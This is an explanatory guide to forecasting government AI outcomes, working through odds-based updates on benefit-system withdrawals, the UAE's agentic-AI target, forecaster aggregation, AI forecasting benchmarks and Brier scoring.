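This example estimates the chance that a government will withdraw a system within five years. The system checks benefit claims and has been in regular use for some time. A pause of more than a year counts as a withdrawal, but adding human reviewers while the system stays in use does not.

The starting estimate is the electronic voting rate of 3 per cent a year, or 14 per cent over five years. Suppose that claimants have sued. A probability is easiest to adjust for one piece of evidence if it is first converted to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 14 per cent chance is odds of 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or 0.163.

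The next step is to ask how much more common lawsuits are among systems that governments withdrew than among systems they kept. In the collection of 61 cancelled systems by Redden and colleagues, ten had faced a legal challenge, or 16 per cent. Nobody has counted lawsuits against systems that survived. If 5 per cent of those faced one (judgement), a lawsuit is about three times as common among the withdrawn systems, so the odds triple:

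0.163 × 3 = 0.489, and 0.489 ÷ 1.489 = 33 per cent

The forecast depends heavily on the 5 per cent. If the true ratio were two, the forecast would be 25 per cent, and if it were five, 45 per cent. The forecast is 33 per cent, but a careful forecaster would accept anything from 25 to 45. The absence of a lawsuit matters much less, lowering the estimate only from 14 to 13 per cent, because most withdrawn systems on the list were never challenged in court.

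A ruling would change the forecast again. If a final defeat for the government multiplies the odds by six and a final victory multiplies them by 0.3 (both judgements), defeat would take the forecast to 75 per cent and victory to 13 per cent. Before the ruling, the forecast has to be the average of those two figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome. That average is 33 per cent only if the government has about a one in three chance of losing, so a forecaster who thinks the claimants will probably win should already be above 33 per cent.

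For example, South Africa's High Court has ruled against the government's automated vetting of grant applicants, and the government has appealed. If the chance that the appeal fails is 60 per cent (judgement), the forecast is 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 13, or about 50 per cent.

### Whether the UAE will announce success

The UAE's plan to move half of its federal government to agentic AI has two possible deadlines, 30 April and 30 November 2028. The first forecast is whether the Cabinet, a federal minister or the state news agency will announce by each date that at least half of federal services or operations have moved.

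The UAE has set itself targets like this before. In May 2013 it gave itself two years to make government services available on mobile phones. As the two years ended, Government of Dubai's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews the Report on the Transition to M-Government Results* (2015) gave the "accomplishment rate" as 96.3 per cent. That was a share of the 337 most important services, according to Emirates 24|7's *Serving residents 24|7… UAE's mGovernment in numbers*, while Gulf News reported that more than 2,000 services had been due to go online. If the two counts cover the same services, the 96.3 per cent rate applied to about one in six of them.

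Two other targets ended in announcements of success. Dubai Media Office reported that Dubai's departments would issue no paper documents after 12 December 2021, and the crown prince declared the objectives achieved a day before the deadline. The federal government set out to cancel at least 2,000 measures by the end of 2024, according to the UAE Government's *Zero Government Bureaucracy programme*. Mohammad Al Gergawi, who now runs the AI project, later announced that the government had eliminated more than 4,000 procedures.

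Two targets for blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger, went differently. In April 2018, the UAE Government's *Emirates Blockchain Strategy 2021* set a target of moving 50 per cent of government transactions onto blockchain by 2021. In June 2025, the government's website still described that aim without giving a result. Dubai had promised to put all "applicable" government transactions on blockchain by 2020. Smart Dubai's *Dubai Blockchain Strategy 2020 Achievements Report* lists 24 uses of the technology, 15 of them finished, including a hotel's digital wallet and a cryptocurrency exchange. It does not give the share of government transactions moved to blockchain.

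| Target | Deadline | Reported result | Declared met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal services on mobile phones | May 2015 | 96.3% of 337 services | Yes |
| Paperless Dubai government | December 2021 | Objectives achieved | Yes |
| 2,000 federal measures cancelled | End of 2024 | Over 4,000 procedures eliminated | Yes |
| Half of federal transactions on blockchain | 2021 | None found | No |
| Dubai's applicable transactions on blockchain | 2020 | 15 of 24 uses finished | No |

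Three of the five targets were met, which gives a base rate of 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5. Five is a small sample, and 60 per cent may be too high because targets that officials quietly forgot are harder to find than ones they celebrated. One of the two failures is also the closest match to the AI plan, because it too promised to move half of government activity onto a new technology.

The AI plan, however, has stronger backing. According to Dubai Media Office, the government will assess ministers on how fast they adopt it. The ministers' own teams choose the indicators, and the wording leaves plenty of room for a generous count. Together, these points double the odds (judgement) to 3 to 1, a 75 per cent chance of an announcement by 30 November 2028. If one in five announcements made by that date would come after April (judgement), the chance of one by 30 April is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60 per cent.

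### Whether anyone will be able to confirm it

The second forecast is whether independent evidence will agree. Under the terms set earlier, it must show that AI agents do some of the work, beyond taking the request, in at least half of federal services. This forecast needs two more judgements.

The first is the chance of an independent count by someone outside the project. Officials reported the results of the earlier targets themselves. Gokulan reports that the new strategy also aims to keep at least 90 per cent of agentic systems within secure government infrastructure, so outsiders will depend on what officials publish. A 25 per cent chance seems generous enough.

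The second is the chance that such a count would find at least half. Here 40 per cent is reasonable. The threshold is fairly low, since an agent only has to do some of the work, and a government is more likely to let outsiders count when it expects a good result. The chance of an announcement that independent evidence then confirms is

0.75 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 7.5 per cent

The same plan has a 75 per cent chance of being declared a success and about an 8 per cent chance of being shown to be one by December 2028. Most of the gap is due to missing evidence, not to a belief that the government will fail. The question about evidence lapses if nobody counts, so the figure to publish for it is 40 per cent, which assumes that someone does. The 8 per cent is for readers who want the chance that the matter will be settled in the government's favour.

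The mobile-phone target shows that a gap can remain even when the announcement is accurate. According to Gulf News' *UAE Government officially paperless*, the official report in 2015 said that few people used some of the new services because they didn't know about them or found them difficult. Sheikh Mohammed responded by setting a target of 80 per cent usage by 2018. Similarly, an AI agent that handles a service few people use would count towards the target of half of services but settle few cases.

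### Combining several forecasters

Other people would choose different weights, and a group's average is usually more accurate than most of its members' estimates. The workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* is a good model for collecting estimates, though its question differed from those above. It asked whether the government would have led the project if someone in the US built an AI system by 2035 that could speed up AI research tenfold. To count as leading the project, the government had to decide when to start and stop training the system, and to acquire the finished model.

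The organisers listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, some of whom had worked at the Defense Department or the CIA. The three-hour online workshop followed a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate).

1. Participants read the questions and definitions in advance, and a professional forecaster trained them in putting numbers on their uncertainty.
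2. Each wrote down a private estimate with reasons.
3. The organisers showed everyone the estimates and reasons under pseudonyms.
4. Participants saw data on 35 past US technologies and could revise their estimates.
5. A facilitator led a discussion of the disagreements.
6. Each participant gave a final estimate, and the organisers took the average.

Unlike some older methods, IDEA doesn't ask the group to reach a consensus, which would have hidden how much people disagreed.

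The data on past technologies covered five reference classes. The government had led the work on 23 per cent of historical AI developments, 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies, 57 per cent of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63 per cent of ambitious science and engineering projects, and 78 per cent of megaprojects. A forecaster who used only one class could have started with an estimate anywhere from 23 to 78 per cent. An interactive tool that gave all five equal weight produced 59 per cent.

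The final average was 34 per cent. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40 per cent, so the result depended on the mix of participants. With ten forecasters and two experts at the same averages, it would have been 30 per cent. Participants also gave a 90 per cent range for each estimate, which on average ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

Eight of the 11 participants said the historical data had led them to raise their estimates, but the changes were small, and people's first estimates closely predicted their last ones (an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect prediction). R² would also be high if everyone had raised their estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't prove on its own that nobody's estimate changed. Uncertainty didn't shrink either. The average range was 49 points wide at the start and 50 at the end. The historical data may have told people little they didn't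 already know, or people may have stuck to the number they had already written down.

The organisers also asked whether the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project, if there was one. Several participants overlooked the "if" at first, so their early answers were invalid. The UAE question about evidence is also conditional, and even professionals misread such questions. A trial run with two or three people would catch this mistake.

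For the lawsuit question, suppose five forecasters give 10, 20, 30, 40 and 75 per cent. The average is 35 and the median is 30. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 32. The choice of method makes little difference here, but it matters when someone is nearly certain. With two forecasters at 1 and 50 per cent, the ordinary average is 26 per cent and the log-odds average is 9. An ordinary average is a sensible default. If the forecaster at 1 per cent has information that the other lacks, it is better to learn what that information is than to rely on a formula.

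### What AI forecasters can add

AI systems now produce forecasts cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a FutureSearch system about an attempt to halve, within 14 years, how often people catch colds. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and put the chance of success at 7 per cent. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but two systems that read the same web pages may make the same mistakes, so a forecaster should count them as roughly one extra forecast (judgement).

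The best evidence on policy in particular comes from *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI can predict what happens to AI policies and whom they affect. One task was to predict whether a policy would pass. The score averages accuracy on policies that passed with accuracy on those that failed, so predicting "no" every time earns 0.5.

| What the prediction used | Score |
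|---|---|
| The text of the proposal alone | 0.80 |
| Only which jurisdiction proposed it | 0.86 |
| The proposal and the events leading up to it | 0.89 |

A language model given the proposal did worse than a simple statistical rule that used only the proposal's origin. When it was also given earlier events, the model did slightly better than the rule. A version with several AI agents scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues don't trust that result because information about the outcome had leaked in.

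The main test used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021. The researchers chose an old model because a newer one's training data might include the outcomes. For the same reason, nobody can fairly test today's far stronger models on these policies. Le and colleagues have instead stored 68 predictions about pending bills, which they can score once the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

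For the forecasts above, this suggests asking an AI system to collect the events around a bill or a lawsuit, and always comparing its answer with the base rate. It also helps to ask several times, because identical requests gave different predictions in a fifth of cases on the smallest test, even at settings meant to make answers repeatable.

The same work reports that members of Congress have introduced 558 bills related to AI since 2015, and 14 of them, or 2.5 per cent, have become law. Some of the others are still pending, so the final share may be a little higher. The 2.5 per cent rate is a useful starting point for any forecast that depends on a particular federal AI bill passing.

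Public forecasts about governments handing decisions to AI are scarce. The nearest question on the forecasting site Metaculus is about the reverse, government taking over AI. *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers control of a company or project before 2029, and its 82 forecasters put the chance at 20 per cent. According to IT Brief UK, a forecast by the research firm Gartner means that AI agents will handle a larger share of routine government decisions and that human review will be a common requirement. To score a forecast like that, a reader needs to know what share, by what date and who will measure it. A forecaster who wants a crowd to compare with may have to post a question first, and the UAE announcement would be a good subject because it has a clear source and deadline.

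### Scoring the answers

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

The forecast of a UAE announcement by 30 November 2028 is 75 per cent. If the announcement comes, the score is (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625. If it doesn't, the score is 0.75², or 0.5625. A forecaster who kept the base rate of 60 per cent would score 0.16 if the announcement comes and 0.36 if it doesn't.

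| Forecast | Score if announced | Score if not |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (adjusted) | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 60% (base rate only) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Doubling the odds, from 60 to 75 per cent, improves the score by about 0.10 if the announcement comes and worsens it by about 0.20 if it doesn't. It improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 67.5 per cent, halfway between the two forecasts. One result can't show which forecaster was better, since a good 75 per cent forecast should miss one time in four. It takes dozens of questions to tell skill from luck, which is a reason to write many small questions instead of one large one.

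Forecasters should also report how much their score improves on the base rate's. Someone who gave every federal AI bill a 2.5 per cent chance would average about 0.024, which looks excellent but requires no skill.

A forecast that has been revised can be scored in more than one way. One method averages the score over the whole period. Suppose the forecaster stays at 75 per cent for 18 months, moves to 95 per cent for the last six, and the announcement comes at the end. The average is (18 × 0.0625 + 6 × 0.0025) ÷ 24, or 0.048. Another method, which Metaculus calls a spot score, uses the forecast at a single moment. Averaging rewards people who keep up with the news, while a spot score is better for comparing people who had the same information.

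The range for the number of states needs a different check. Over many forecasts, about eight in ten of the true values should fall inside the 80 per cent ranges. For a single question, the forecaster can score the yes-or-no forecast of whether the number will be 10 or more.

### What should change the forecasts by the end of 2028

The table lists events that would justify revising the forecast. The size of each revision is a judgement, except the one for a missed April deadline, which follows from the forecasts already made.

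| When | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 January 2027 | Le and colleagues score their stored predictions | None directly. If AI clearly beats the jurisdiction rule, give AI forecasts more weight in the average |
| 2027 and 2028 | New US federal inventories show high-impact uses retiring at 8% a year | Withdrawal of a system without a lawsuit: 14% to 24% |
| March 2027 | The UAE's assistant, Mira, is due, but doesn't launch in 2027 | UAE announcement by November 2028: 75% to 67% |
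| Any time | The UAE publishes a full list of services and shows which use agents | Chance of an independent count: 25% to 60%. Announcement with confirmation: 8% to 18% |
| Any time | The UAE redefines its target as half of federal *entities* | Announcement as defined here: 75% to 60% |
| Any time | A final court ruling on a system | Withdrawal: 33% to 75% if the government loses, or to 13% if it wins |
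| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for high-risk AI begin to apply | Withdrawal of an EU benefits system that uses AI: 14% to 20% |
| 30 April 2028 | The first UAE deadline passes with no announcement | UAE announcement by November: 75% to 38% |
| End of 2028 | Four or more states have the benefits law, after a first law in 2027 | Chance that the idea catches on: 53% to 87% |
| End of 2028 | No second state has followed a first law passed in 2027 | Chance that the idea catches on: 53% to 36% |

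The April change is larger than people may expect. The first forecast was a 60 per cent chance of an announcement by 30 April and a 15 per cent chance of one between then and November. Once April passes without an announcement, the chance of one by November falls from 75 per cent to 15 out of 40, or 38 per cent. Staying at 75 per cent would be inconsistent with the first forecast.

Redefining the target would make it easier to meet, but the question is about services or operations, so a claim about entities wouldn't settle it. This is why the revision is downward. A month before the 2015 deadline, Sheikh Mohammed reminded officials of it by posting a picture of his tweet from two years earlier. A similar reminder in March 2028 would be an informal sign that April is the effective deadline.

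Data on actual government AI from the federal inventories could replace electronic voting as the reference class, which would be more useful than moving one forecast. If agencies retire 8 per cent of these uses each year, the chance of withdrawal within five years is 34 per cent. The 24 per cent in the table is halfway between that and the electronic voting figure. The replacement should be only partial at first because federal AI use is concentrated in a handful of large agencies, according to Brookings, so one agency clearing out old tools could produce most of the retirements.

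The table leaves out the possibility that Congress ties federal money to automated benefit decisions, because it is so unlikely. If that happened, the weight on the helmet-law curve should rise from 10 per cent to about 70 per cent (a judgement), and the forecast would move towards 50 states. A federal ban would move the forecast towards zero. Only 2.5 per cent of AI bills become law, so neither event deserves much weight before it happens.

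### Errors that show up in the scores

Forecasters can easily count the same driver twice without noticing. In the lawsuit example, one set of wrongful debts might lead to a court case, bad press and an ombudsman's investigation. If the forecaster triples the odds for the court case and doubles them for each of the others, the forecast rises from 14 to 66 per cent. Counting the court case alone would give 33 per cent. If 33 is right, the mistake adds about 0.11, the square of the gap between the two forecasts, to the expected Brier score. Over many such questions, events forecast at 66 per cent would happen only a third of the time. To avoid this, the forecaster can ask how likely each new sign would have been anyway, given the signs already counted. Once claimants have sued over wrongful debts, a critical newspaper story is nearly certain and should barely move the forecast.

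Ranges are usually too narrow because the forecaster has picked one scenario and described only the uncertainty within it. Someone who was sure that the benefits law would spread like charter schools might give a range of 12 to 20 states. On the weights used here, that scenario has only a 32 per cent chance, so a range stated as 80 per cent certain would contain the answer less than a third of the time. The workshop's ranges describe uncertainty about a probability, so a single yes-or-no outcome cannot show whether 11 to 61 per cent was too wide or too narrow.

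Scoring a forecast on a government's announcement instead of on evidence can make the score misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance that AI agents will be doing some of the work in half of the UAE's federal services, and the government announces that they are. Scored on the announcement, the forecast gets 0.0625. If agents turn up in only 30 per cent of a sample of services, it gets a much worse 0.5625. Questions about announcements also nearly always resolve, while questions about evidence often lapse because nobody counted, so a forecaster's average score will mostly reflect skill at predicting announcements. Lapsed questions should stay on the record with the reason they lapsed, and the forecaster should report the two kinds of score separately.
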